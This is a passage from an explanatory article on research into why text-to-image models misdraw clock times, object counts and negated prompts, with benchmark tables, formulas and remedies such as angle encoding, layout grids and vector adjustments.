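In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) first tested four older models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1. They asked each one for clocks at all 48 quarter-hours in 20 styles. Fewer than 1% of the clocks had both hands within 6° of the correct position, which is one minute for the minute hand. Clocks showing random times would meet this standard about 0.3% of the time, so the requested time had almost no effect on what these models drew. Although the prompts asked for many different times, 10:10 was the most common time among readable clocks from Stable Diffusion 3.5 (34%) and Flux.1 (26%), and also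 from the newer Flux.2 (48%) and Google's Nano Banana (47%).

Their remedy skips both words and pictures and gives the model the two angles. A plain number is a poor way to do this, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers. Güzelant and colleagues therefore represent each angle θ by a pair:

$$\phi(\theta) = (\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$$

At 7:15 the hour hand is at 217.5° and the minute hand at 90°, so their (sine, cosine) pairs are about (−0.61, −0.79) and (1, 0). A small network turns these four numbers into two vectors, one for each hand. The program inserts the vectors into the prompt as if they were words, just before "hour hand" and "minute hand", and the text encoder processes the whole sentence as usual. The researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained only the small network and a small set of adjustments to the denoising network of Stable Diffusion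 2.1, the oldest model in the comparison.

The training set had 10,406 clock images. A program rendered each clock at a known time, and an image generator then redrew it in a realistic style, keeping the same outlines. The images covered 712 of the 720 times a 12-hour dial can show, and 10:10 appeared less often than the average time.

Two further steps improved accuracy. In 55% of the training examples, the researchers restricted each vector's influence to the region of its own hand. In 30% they restricted it to the whole clock, and in the remaining 15% they left it free. This taught the model which vector belongs to which hand, so nobody had to mark the hands later. Without this gradual loosening, accuracy (as read by GPT-5.6) fell from 72% to 20%. A second round of training then penalised the model for swapping the hour and minute hands, which added 5 to 12 points.

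The finished model placed both hands within 6° of their correct positions in 63% to 78% of images, depending on which of three automatic readers checked them. Human readers put the figure at 75% on a smaller sample. The model did about as well in styles missing from its training set as in familiar ones. For times off the quarter-hour, accuracy was 78% according to a specialised clock-reading network but 51% and 47% according to the two language models, so the precise figure is uncertain. Accuracy also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 11 points across three runs.

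As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the same Stable Diffusion 2.1 with ordinary text in place of the vectors, and accuracy stayed below 1%. Describing the hands in words didn't help either, which matches Cazzaniga's result. So training on clocks showing nearly every time, with 10:10 no longer dominant, was not enough to teach this model to draw a time given in text. Accuracy depended on how the time was encoded, and even small changes to the encoding mattered. With one plain number per angle in place of the sine and cosine, accuracy was again below 1%.

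Text can convey a clock time to an image generator, since GPT 2.5 drew the requested time from text. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is an old model, its encoder stayed fixed, and the training set of 10,406 images was small, with only about 14 for each hour-and-minute combination. A larger model trained on far more labelled clocks might learn to draw the requested time from text alone, as OpenAI's models may have done.

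Güzelant and colleagues used the same method for fractions of round objects, such as a pizza with 40% left, which is closer to the wine glass problem. The four older models came within ten percentage points of the requested fraction about 20% of the time, roughly the same as guessing, and the fractions they drew had no correlation with those in the prompts. They tended to draw whole pizzas or a conventional slice. With the angle vectors, Stable Diffusion 2.1 reached 89.5%. It did almost as well on 14 kinds of object that weren't included in this training (88.8%) and on fractions between those it was trained on (84.9%).

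The method needs training pictures with exact angles for each new kind of quantity, and the researchers trained the clock and fraction models separately. It covers only quantities that can be represented on a circle, and slices thinner than 5°, the minimum in the training set, remained difficult.

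## Why do image generators get the number of objects wrong?

Image generators have struggled with both object counts and clock times, which are easy to check. Kajić, Wiles and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (2024) that even the most advanced models of the time could draw an exact number of objects only when the number was small, and that success depended heavily on context.

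Models were not much better in March 2025. Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*, asked 15 models for pictures of 1 to 15 objects. Each model had four attempts at a prompt and succeeded if at least one picture had the right number. The success rate was between about 60% and 80% for one to five objects and 10% to 30% for six to ten. For eleven to fifteen, almost every model stayed below 10%. If the four attempts were independent, a 10% success rate means a single picture is right less than 3% of the time. Guo and colleagues also tried splitting large requests into several smaller groups, which generally didn't help.

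### A test with up to 100 objects

*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) extended the range to 100. Its 640,000 prompts cover 1,600 kinds of object and come from 160,000 requests, half for one kind of object and half for two. Each request appears in four versions, with or without a layout hint such as a grid, and with or without added words like "blurry", "merged" or "cropped". Half of the prompts therefore ask for a flawed picture, which probably lowers the scores.

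Three object detectors (programs that find and label things in images) do the counting. A detector gives each object it finds a confidence between 0 and 1. The program adds up these confidences, leaving out those below a cut-off, and averages the three totals to get an estimated count n̂. The cut-off is 0.7 for requests of up to three objects and falls to 0.3 for ten or more. For n objects of one kind, the score is

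$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|\hat{n} - n|}{n}\right)$$

If a prompt asks for 20 cats and the estimated count is 15, the picture scores 0.75, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that three pictures in four are right. A correct picture can also lose points. If a prompt asks for ten cats and the picture shows ten well-drawn ones, but every detector finds each cat with a confidence of 0.8, the confidences add up to an estimated count of eight and the picture scores 0.8.

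Wadhwa and colleagues tested nine systems, including two ordinary open models, SDXL and FLUX.2 [dev], and two research methods that control where objects go, CountGen and Bounded Attention. These four drew over ten million images in total. The table gives their scores on requests for one kind of object. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated score of a model that always draws sixteen objects, whatever number is requested, with each object detected at full confidence.

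| Objects requested | SDXL | FLUX.2 [dev] | Bounded Attention | CountGen | Always sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 0.553 | 0.560 | 0.623 | 0.692 | 0.49 |
| 26–50 | 0.360 | 0.367 | 0.442 | 0.485 | 0.44 |
| 51–75 | 0.222 | 0.231 | 0.284 | 0.311 | 0.26 |
| 76–100 | 0.076 | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.129 | 0.18 |

Every system gets much worse as the requested number rises. But the imaginary model beats both ordinary models above 25 objects and all four systems above 75, although some of its advantage comes from its full confidence. So we can't tell from these scores whether a model that misses a large number still draws more objects when the prompt asks for more.

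The other five systems are commercial (OpenAI's image generation, Gemini, Sora, Midjourney and Grok) and received only 3,200 of the prompts. None of their scores shown reached 0.75 for up to 25 objects or exceeded 0.16 for more than 75. These results are a poor guide to how the systems perform in late 2026, because Wadhwa and colleagues collected the images between January 2025 and July 2026. The OpenAI images date from January and February 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL·E 3.

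The high-count scores are also uncertain because even people struggle to count the objects in crowded pictures. Three people counted the objects in 14,400 of the images. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for requests of up to 25 objects, 0.58 for 26 to 50 and 0.33 above 75. The correlation between human and detector counts also fell, from over 0.8 to about 0.4. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore treat requests for more than 50 objects as a stress test.

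Automatic checks can go wrong with small numbers too. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people's judgments of pictures from two image generators with those of AI models given several kinds of instructions. The pictures showed two to six things, such as chairs or the drawers of a dresser. Every combination of AI model and instructions showed a smaller gap between the generators than people's judgments did, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. GPT-5.5 gave the right number of clover leaflets for only about 60% of the pictures that people could count.

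### What the models of 2026 can do

The best commercial models have become much better at producing small numbers of objects. In *LogicVal*, Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026) asked models for scenes of three to nine simple solids that also met one other condition, such as containing at least three red objects. Two of the researchers checked the pictures by hand. Gemini 3 Pro Image (also called Nano Banana Pro) met both requirements 85% of the time, and 89% of its pictures passed when the total was ignored. For GPT-Image-2 the figures were 58% and 83%, so about a quarter of its pictures failed only because the total was wrong. The researchers ran GPT-Image-2 at a low-quality setting to save money, and it might do better at a higher one.

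These models still fail most harder requests. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) includes a quantity and precision category, which covers large numbers of objects, exact ratios and angles, and instrument readings. Nano Banana Pro met every hard condition in 17.1% of these tasks, GPT-Image-2.5 (released by OpenAI on 8 September 2026) in 13.2%, and Seedream 5.0 Pro in 10.4%. The scores are low partly because Hu and colleagues kept only prompts that most of a panel of five models failed. The panel included GPT-Image-2 but not GPT-Image-2.5, so the rise from 5.2% to 13.2% between them may overstate the improvement.

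There is more detailed evidence for open models. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, tested five of them on requests for 2 to 30 objects, and people who never saw the requests counted 3,088 of the pictures. For each comparison, the researchers kept the starting noise the same, changed only the number in the prompt, and checked whether the larger request produced more objects. If a model ignored the number, it would get this order right half of the time. (The calculation leaves out pairs with equal counts.)

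| Model | Right order, 2 to 8 objects | Right order, 12 to 25 objects | Exact count, 12 to 30 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80% | 57% | 4% |
| SDXL | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 78% | 21% |

All five generators respond to small numbers. Past ten, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium practically stop responding, while FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image still draw more objects for bigger numbers. For comparison, Yue and Vance simulated a guesser whose counts are typically off by a third to a half, and it would get the order right 72% to 80% of the time. The figures in the table are rough because they are based on 16 kinds of object. For example, the 95% interval for FLUX.1-dev's 47% runs from 30% to 64%.

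### Objects that merge

Wadhwa and colleagues propose a simple mathematical model of one way image generators can lose objects. In the model, a picture has M places where an object can stand clear of its neighbours, and each of n objects lands in one of them at random. Two objects that land in the same place merge and look like one.

A given place stays empty if all n objects miss it, which happens with probability (1 − 1/M)ⁿ. The expected number of visible objects is therefore

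$$M\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^{n}\right]$$

With M = 100 and n = 10, the expected number of distinct objects is 100 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) = 9.56, so about 0.44 objects are missing on average. The chance that all ten stay separate is 0.99 × 0.98 × … × 0.91, or 63%. With thirty objects, about 4 are missing on average, and the chance that all stay separate is below 1%.

The loss grows so quickly because it depends on the number of pairs of objects. Each pair has a 1-in-M chance of sharing a place, so the expected loss for n objects is roughly n(n − 1)/(2M) when n is small compared with M. Ten objects form 45 pairs, and thirty form 435.

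Now suppose that the image generator places objects with some coordination. With probability 1 − q an object goes straight to an empty place, and with probability q it lands at random as before. If r places are already occupied, the next object adds 1 − qr/M visible objects on average. Adding these up over n objects gives

$$\frac{M}{q}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{q}{M}\right)^{n}\right]$$

At q = 0.5 and M = 100, an average of 200 × (1 − 0.995³⁰) = 27.9 of thirty objects are visible, so the average number missing drops from about 4 to about 2. The table compares this average for several requests.

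| Objects requested | Random placement | Half coordinated (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 21.2 |

NumBench offers some support for this. Prompts that asked for a grid scored 0.45 on average, compared with 0.31 for those that described a scene and 0.32 for those that asked for a random arrangement. But Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that a grid may also lead to larger objects and plainer backgrounds, which make the objects easier to detect.

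The size of the losses is a bigger problem for the model. With M = 100, about two thirds of 88 requested objects should remain visible, yet the four systems scored only 0.08 to 0.13 in that range. A much smaller M would lower the prediction, but then no picture could contain more than that smaller number of objects. Yue and Vance got Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw 33 to 36 objects after a little further training, so a very low ceiling seems unlikely, at least for that system.

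Merging also can't explain extra objects, such as the extra kittens in some of Wadhwa and colleagues' examples, or why a model's scenes tend toward a certain size. In the collision model, a larger request always gives more visible objects on average. But in Yue and Vance's tests, FLUX.1-dev typically drew fewer objects as the requested number rose, and only one or two when the prompt specified thirty. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium typically drew between four and nine objects for any large number requested. Collisions may account for a few missing objects in a crowd, but these two models must have some other problem.

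### Captions, text encoders and starting noise

Captions are an obvious suspect, as they were for clocks and left-handed writers, since few people write "seventeen geese" under a photograph.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, tested whether training on accurate captions improves counting. They made up to 500,000 correctly captioned pictures by pasting drawings of objects onto grey backgrounds, with every number from 1 to 50 equally common. They trained three existing models further on these pictures, then tested them on prompts for rabbits, which the training pictures didn't include. FLUX.1-dev's average error fell from 13.8 objects to 4.3 after training on only 1,000 pictures, but was still 4.5 after training on 500,000. FLUX.1-dev was the largest of the three, but its average error was only slightly lower than the smallest model's at every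 training set size. Every trained version drew the exact number less than 23% of the time.

Good captions therefore seem to help a model get the number roughly, but not exactly, right. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is inherent in diffusion models. This conclusion is probably too strong, because they trained only a small set of adjustments to each model. Models trained from scratch on images with known counts are a better test of what diffusion can learn.

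The text encoder doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either. Yue and Vance trained a simple predictor to estimate a number from the output of one of the encoders in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The predictor correctly ordered large numbers it hadn't been trained on 89% of the time, compared with 98% for small ones. So the encoder's output contains at least rough information about size, although this doesn't show that it distinguishes 23 from 24. The two models that respond best to large numbers both use a language model as their encoder, which might help. But SDXL, which has only an older type of encoder, did no worse than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has both that type and a newer one.

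Another possibility is that the starting noise settles the number early in denoising, before the prompt has much effect. Zhao and colleagues found evidence for this in a model they trained. When they asked for 30 to 50 objects, each patch of noise tended to produce particular counts, largely regardless of the number in the prompt.

Yue and Vance's experiments with off-the-shelf models that had not been trained on counts complicate this account. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, changing a large number in the prompt while keeping the same noise left the overall arrangement much the same. But the count changed about as much as it did with completely new noise, and asking for the larger number produced more objects in only half of the image pairs. Replacing only the noise patterns smaller than an eighth of the image also preserved the arrangement, but it changed the count about two thirds as much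 as changing the number had. So the early layout determines where the group of objects goes, while finer details of the noise affect how many objects are in it.

The number in the prompt affects the early steps of denoising, but it doesn't push the count in the right direction. Yue and Vance tried to fix this by training the model on 1,653 of its own pictures with correct counts, and it learned numbers up to about twelve. A control copy, trained on the same pictures with the counts shuffled, drew 33 to 36 objects whether the prompt asked for twelve or twenty-five. The model can evidently draw many objects, but it hasn't learned how many objects each number means. This is similar to the image generators that copied "2:35" onto a watch and left the hands at 10:10.

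### Giving the model a layout

When a model can't produce the right number of objects from a prompt, a program can lay them out first. Yue and Vance cut an object out of one of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's own pictures, pasted the requested number of copies into a grid, and added heavy noise. The model then denoised this grid instead of pure noise. People counted the right number of objects in 59% of the results, compared with 4% from the prompt alone. Describing the grid in words didn't work, and a detector found the right number in at most 6.9% of those pictures.

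The grid also had more effect than the prompt when the two conflicted on the number of objects. When Yue and Vance planted one number of objects and requested another, three models kept the planted number in 50% to 64% of pictures, after a correction for chance, and drew the requested number in 3.5% or fewer. The models still followed the prompt on what to draw. When the grid held twenty of one object and the prompt requested another of similar shape, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew most of the grid as the requested object in 75% of pictures.

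Zhao and colleagues earlier added layouts to the starting noise in a similar way. On their grey-background test, the share of images with the exact count rose from 20.0% to 85.3%, and from 3.8% to 75.0% for more than thirty objects. The gain was smaller on natural-looking scenes of two to six objects, from 74.8% to 86.3%, partly because the model was already fairly good at those.

Other methods give the model a list of boxes, one per object. Two such models, GLIGEN and InstanceAssemble, drew the right number of objects in 46% and 68% of Yue and Vance's tests on 12 to 30 objects. On NumBench, CountGen scored 0.692 for up to 25 objects, against 0.553 for SDXL, but its lead shrank above 75 objects, where the scores were 0.129 and 0.076. Layouts can also make pictures worse. Yue and Vance's grids lowered a standard measure of image quality, and *ABACUS*, a paper on another remedy, notes that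 layout planners often leave out objects or produce rigid arrangements at higher counts.

Developers can use feedback from a counter instead of planning. The simplest way is to generate several pictures and keep the best, but even with four attempts at each prompt, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium produced the exact number at most 6.2% of the time for counts above ten. Developers can also reward a model during training for getting the count right. Yue and Vance tested versions of the same model that had been rewarded for small numbers. These versions got the order right 92% to 95% of the time for two to eight objects, up from 88%, but did no better than chance for large numbers.

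Feedback from an automatic counter can help an image generator only as far as the counter is accurate. On clean grids of 12 to 30 known objects, the best of Yue and Vance's three detectors was exact only 76% to 79% of the time, so a system that relied on it would reject many correct pictures. *ABACUS* (2026) avoids a separate detector by using one model that can both interpret and generate images, and training its image generation with rewards based on its own interpretation. Those rewards are still only as accurate as the model's counting.

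Rewriting the prompt now helps more than it did in Guo and colleagues' tests. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote GenOlympiad's prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's success rate on quantity and precision rose from 13.2% to 24.3%. With PromptEnhancer, a smaller rewriting model, the rate reached only 16.7%. Hu and colleagues also had language models write code for a web page that draws the picture, so a loop can place an exact number of objects. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 40.8% of the quantity and precision tasks this way, more than twice the rate of Nano Banana Pro. The pictures were less attractive, though, averaging 4.61 out of 10 for aesthetics across all the tasks, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

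## Why do image generators draw things they were told to leave out?

Many image generators draw a lamp when asked for a desk without one, even though drawing zero lamps sounds easier than drawing seven.

A prompt can negate an object ("a desk without a lamp"), an attribute ("a non-red cup") or a relation ("a backpack that is not above a parking meter"). When an attribute is negated, the picture still needs a cup, and the model has to pick another colour. When a relation is negated, both things must appear in some other arrangement. The wording varies too. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, distinguish grammatical negation ("no streetlights") from prefixes and suffixes ("unlit") and from words with an opposite meaning ("dirty" for "not clean"). A model can learn "dirty" from pictures of dirty things, much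 as it learns "red", but "no" doesn't correspond to anything visible in a picture.

Some successes on prompts that use negation are accidental. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NEGT2IBENCH*, point out that cups rarely fly, so a model can draw "a cup that is not flying" correctly even if it ignores "not". A model can also avoid drawing a wooden bench by drawing no bench at all.

### Captions rarely mention what is missing

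People usually caption what they can see. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, counted negation words in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 414 million captioned web images, and found them in only 0.70% of the captions. Many of these had nothing to do with the picture, such as "You will NOT fail with this technique" in the caption for a photograph of ribs. Even people who describe photographs for research rarely mention an absence. *Pragmatic factors in image description* (2016) covers two collections with five descriptions per picture. When a picture had any description containing a negation, usually only one of its five did (86% of such pictures in one collection and 72% in the other).

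Park, Lee and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Many image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion, use CLIP's text encoder. For 40 features of faces, CLIP had to choose between a caption such as "a photo of a person wearing glasses" and the same caption with "not wearing". It was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

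Naming an object in order to exclude it can make an image generator more likely to draw it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of desks, 400 of them with a lamp. The word "lamp" appears in the captions of 100 of those 400 photographs and 2 of the other 600, both of which read "without a lamp". Suppose the model learns which words go with which pictures, but not how "without" changes the meaning of the words after it. Given the prompt "a desk", it draws a lamp 40% of the time. Given "a desk without a lamp", it draws one 98% of the time, because 100 of the 102 photographs with "lamp" in their captions contain a lamp. Stronger guidance would raise that share further. A user of this model who wants no lamp would do better not to mention one, though real text encoders are less crude.

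Leaving the word out of the prompt doesn't always help, because the rest of the scene can also lead the model to draw the object. Park, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation without Confusion* that models reliably leave bread out of a room but often draw it in "a bakery without bread". Most photographs of bakeries probably show bread, so models draw it by default, as they do the gap at the top of the wine glass.

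### The negative prompt

Many diffusion programs have a second text box for unwanted things, called the negative prompt. The user types "a desk" in the main box and "lamp" in the other. The program then applies the usual guidance formula, but with the prediction for the negative prompt in place of the unconditional one:

$$\text{guided} = \text{negative} + w \times (\text{positive} - \text{negative})$$

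Suppose the network would brighten a patch of the canvas by 0.3 for the prompt "a desk" and by 0.8 for the negative prompt "lamp". At a guidance scale of w = 5, the guided change is 0.8 + 5 × (0.3 − 0.8) = −1.7, so the patch gets darker and a glowing lamp is less likely to form there.

The program doesn't have to interpret "without", because the user has already separated what they want from what they don't. Typing "no lamp" into the second box would be a mistake, since a model that interpreted the phrase correctly would steer away from desks without lamps.

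At w = 1 the two negative terms cancel, so a negative prompt does nothing in fast models that run without guidance. A negative prompt of "red" may also remove red from the tablecloth as well as the cup, and "above" has no appearance of its own to steer away from. Elfatairy and colleagues left the negative prompt empty to test whether a model can follow a negation written in the main prompt.

### The same scene with and without

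Gautam and colleagues built T2I-NSI, a benchmark that pairs each negated prompt with a positive version. In one pair, the first prompt asks for an ambulance on a rural road and the second asks for the same road with no ambulance. The benchmark contains 759,869 pairs covering 5,082 objects. The researchers generated both pictures for about 152,000 pairs with each of three open models, and for 228 to 1,200 pairs with each of three commercial ones. Where a system allowed it, they started both pictures from the same noise.

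Three programs then estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely it is that the forbidden thing appears in each picture. They are CLIP, a model that answers questions about images, and an object detector. The benchmark takes the median of the three and calculates

$$\text{NSI} = R^{+} - R^{-}$$

where R⁺ is the estimate when the prompt asks for the thing and R⁻ the estimate when it forbids it. If the ambulance gets 0.9 in one picture and 0.1 in the other, the index is 0.8. A model that ignores "no" scores about 0. The overall figure is an average that leaves out pairs with R⁺ below 0.3 and gives less weight to pairs on which the three programs disagree.

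| Model | Index | Pairs tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.093 | 1,200 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 0.090 | 717 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.038 | 151,970 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.031 | 151,970 |
| Midjourney v7 (grammatical negation only) | 0.027 | 228 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.020 | 151,970 |

Different language models wrote the prompts for the open and the commercial systems, so Gautam and colleagues also ran the open models on the commercial systems' prompts. The gap remained, with GPT-Image-1.5 scoring 0.093 and the open models averaging 0.027. Opposites such as "dirty" were the easiest form of negation for all three open models. FLUX.2 [klein] scored 0.058 on opposites, 0.029 on words like "unlit" and 0.027 on grammatical negation. Forbidden relations (0.022) were harder than forbidden objects (0.051).

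In 13% to 17% of pairs, the thing clearly appeared in both pictures, whether the prompt asked for it or forbade it. In 9% to 13%, it was only partly suppressed. The open models succeeded cleanly in less than 0.3% of pairs, and the commercial ones in at most 2%. The models almost never drew the thing only when the prompt forbade it, which happened 5 times in about 456,000 tests of the open models. Most other pairs got no verdict, because the programs couldn't detect the thing with enough confidence even when the prompt asked for it.

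The definition of an inversion was strict because it required the thing to score 0.3 or less when requested, and only about 0.6% of pairs scored that low. Without this rule, the thing scored more than 0.1 higher when forbidden than when requested in 4% to 8% of pairs. But human judges saw an inversion in only 3 of 600 cases, so inversions are probably rare.

The size of the index is much less reliable. CLIP's estimates mostly fell between 0.58 and 0.63 and differed by 0.004 or less, on average, between the two kinds of prompt. The detector's differed by at most 0.011, and only the question-answering model's differed much, by 0.09 to 0.16. Because two of the three programs' estimates barely change, the median stays close to zero even when an image generator does leave out what it was told to, so an index of 0.038 doesn't mean that the generator follows 4% of negations.

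To check the three programs' judgments, nine people rated pictures from FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image-2512. They counted clean successes in 6.2% of pairs, compared with 0.5% for the programs. They also saw the forbidden thing in 87% of the pictures that should have lacked it, using a cut-off that the researchers chose after looking at the ratings. Nobody rated the commercial models' pictures, so the evidence for those models' lead comes only from the programs.

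### Forbidden colours and positions

NegT2IBench, the benchmark by Elfatairy and colleagues, tests negated attributes and relations rather than absent objects. Its 4,800 prompts cover colour, material and four kinds of relation (direction, distance, relative size and depth). Each prompt contains up to two positive statements and up to two negated ones, and every object it names must appear in the image. Within a category, prompts with the same number of statements name the same number of objects, so a lower score on "a non-red cup" than on "a red cup" isn't due to a more crowded scene.

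The table gives the share of pictures that met every requirement. Each model drew four pictures per prompt.

| Model | One requested property | One forbidden property | Two of each | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2% | 48.7% | 6.2% | 31.4% |
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% | 6.4% | 31.3% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 66.2% | 44.7% | 8.4% | 30.3% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% | 4.7% | 26.6% |
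| FLUX.2 [klein] | 72.8% | 29.0% | 4.8% | 26.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% | 5.2% | 26.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.9% | 47.5% | 3.8% | 24.6% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 63.7% | 31.4% | 4.9% | 24.6% |
| HiDream-I1 | 54.8% | 43.9% | 4.1% | 24.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% | 0.5% | 14.5% |

Every model except Stable Diffusion 1.5 did worse when the prompt forbade a property than when it requested one, by 23 points on average. Of the statements that failed, 41.5% failed because the picture showed what the prompt had forbidden.

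The drop was largest for colour, from 85.0% to 31.3%. The benchmark uses ten colours, so a model that picked one at random would avoid the forbidden colour nine times in ten. The much lower score suggests that naming a colour makes a model more likely to draw it. The evidence is indirect, though, because the forbidden colour was sometimes the object's usual one. Comparing the results with those for prompts that mention no colour would separate the two effects, but neither benchmark includes such prompts.

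Stable Diffusion 1.5 is so poor at giving objects a requested colour or position that it often avoids a forbidden one by accident, so its better score on forbidden properties doesn't show that it understands "not". FLUX.2 [klein] is much better at drawing what is named in the prompt, including what it was told to leave out. Janus-Pro-7B's first place on forbidden properties is hard to interpret because it may also be avoiding them by accident.

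The automatic scoring seems better here than in T2I-NSI. Detectors find the objects, and fixed rules check their colours and positions. On 600 pictures, the program's agreement with the majority of three people scored 72, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. A single person's agreement with the other two scored 66. The comparison slightly favours the program, because the researchers had set its thresholds on 140 of the same pictures. The program passed 36.8% of the pictures and people passed 34.3%, so the scores in the table may be slightly too high.

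The rules are more lenient with negated relations. If the positions are ambiguous, the program finds no relation, so a forbidden one counts as absent. This accounts for 19% of the successes on forbidden relations and more than half of those on depth.

Elfatairy and colleagues also tried using AI models that answer questions about pictures to judge the images. All eight agreed less with people when the question contained a negation ("is the bench non-wooden?") than when it didn't ("is the bench wooden?"). The judges evidently share some of the generators' trouble with negation, so it makes sense to phrase the questions positively, as both benchmarks do.

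### Do the two benchmarks agree?

T2I-NSI and NegT2IBench both show that negation is a serious weakness of open models, but their results don't establish which model is best. GPT-Image-1.5 leads T2I-NSI, but NegT2IBench tested no commercial models, and T2I-NSI doesn't include BLIP3-o NEXT or FLUX.2-dev, which lead NegT2IBench.

T2I-NSI and NegT2IBench overlap only on FLUX.2 [klein] and close relatives of two other models. T2I-NSI ranks FLUX.2 [klein] first, Qwen-Image second and Stable Diffusion 3.5 third, but NegT2IBench's scores for one forbidden property reverse that order. This is partly because T2I-NSI also measures whether a model draws the thing when asked, while those scores only measure whether it is absent. Adding each model's NegT2IBench scores for one requested and one forbidden property gives a rough equivalent of the T2I-NSI index. The sums are 101.8, 102.7 and 105.4, which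 is nearly a tie, and the different model versions and prompts could easily explain the remaining differences.

Newer commercial models are probably better at leaving things out, but no published test seems to measure how they handle negation alone. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated how well pictures matched their prompts, and GPT Image 2 scored 8.96 out of 10, up from 7.64 for GPT Image 1.5. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes negation in a "grammar" category with pronouns and consistency between objects. The ten strongest models averaged 81.8% on it, compared with 67.4% for all 35, but the category is too mixed to show how often models follow an instruction to leave something out.

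### Changing the text vectors

If the text encoder causes these failures, a better encoder should reduce them. Park, Lee and colleagues used AI models to write 229,000 captions that correctly state what a picture lacks, and trained CLIP's text encoder on them. They then put the new encoder, NegationCLIP, into Stable Diffusion 1.4 without retraining the rest of the model. On 107 prompts containing negation, the success rate rose from 29.5% to 44.9%.

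Elfatairy and colleagues found almost no gain when they made the same swap in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its score on all prompts rose from 14.5% to 14.9%, within the margin of error, and its score on prompts with one forbidden property rose from 44.1% to 44.3%. The two versions ran at different guidance weights (9.0 and 7.5), so the comparison isn't clean. The earlier test also included absent objects, such as "a street with no lights", and used an automatic judge that did worst of the eight that Elfatairy and colleagues compared. Still, the small gain makes sense, because an encoder can give "not red" its own vectors, but the denoising network has never learned what to draw for them.

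DeRO, the method of Park, Singh and colleagues, instead moves the prompt's vectors towards something the network can already draw. For "a bakery without bread" it works like this:

1. A language model writes one set of prompts that strongly suggest bread, such as a bakery counter stacked with loaves. It writes another set that describes the wanted scene without any negation, such as a bakery with empty display racks.
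2. The text encoder converts both sets into vectors. For each set, the program finds the straight line that best fits the vectors.
3. The program adjusts the original prompt's vectors x with the formula

$$\hat{x} = (I - P_B)P_S\,x + P_S(I - P_B)\,x$$

Here P_S moves a vector to the nearest point on the empty-bakery line, and I − P_B subtracts from a vector its nearest point on the bread line. The formula applies the two operations in both orders and adds the results. Only subtracting the bread would also remove some of the bakery's look, which the full formula partly restores. The image generator then runs as usual on the new vectors, with its parameters unchanged.

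The test of DeRO used 480 prompts that each named an object to leave out. An AI model answered questions about each picture to produce a score between 0 and 1.

| Model | Without DeRO | With DeRO |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.460 | 0.595 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.512 | 0.610 |
| SDXL | 0.476 | 0.518 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.661 | 0.842 |

DeRO's gains depend heavily on the prompt's wording. FLUX.1's score rose from 0.250 to 0.667 for prompts with "without" but fell from 0.845 to 0.765 for prompts with "missing". An earlier method, which changes the network's internal attention instead of the text vectors, scored 0.826 on FLUX.1, nearly as high as DeRO. In a study with 32 people, DeRO's pictures got a preference score of 0.54 for matching the prompt, compared with 0.35 for the attention method and 0.12 for the unmodified model.

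In DeRO, the language model works out what a bakery without bread looks like, and the vectors carry that description to the generator, which doesn't learn what "without" means. The main comparison doesn't include the simpler approach of using "a bakery with empty display racks" as the prompt, so it's unclear how much the vector arithmetic adds. Park, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the quality of the language model's prompts, and leave relations for future work.

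## What do the benchmarks of composition measure?

NumBench and the two negation benchmarks each test one kind of request. When developers claim that a new model is good at composition in general, they usually cite a benchmark that mixes objects, colours, numbers and positions.

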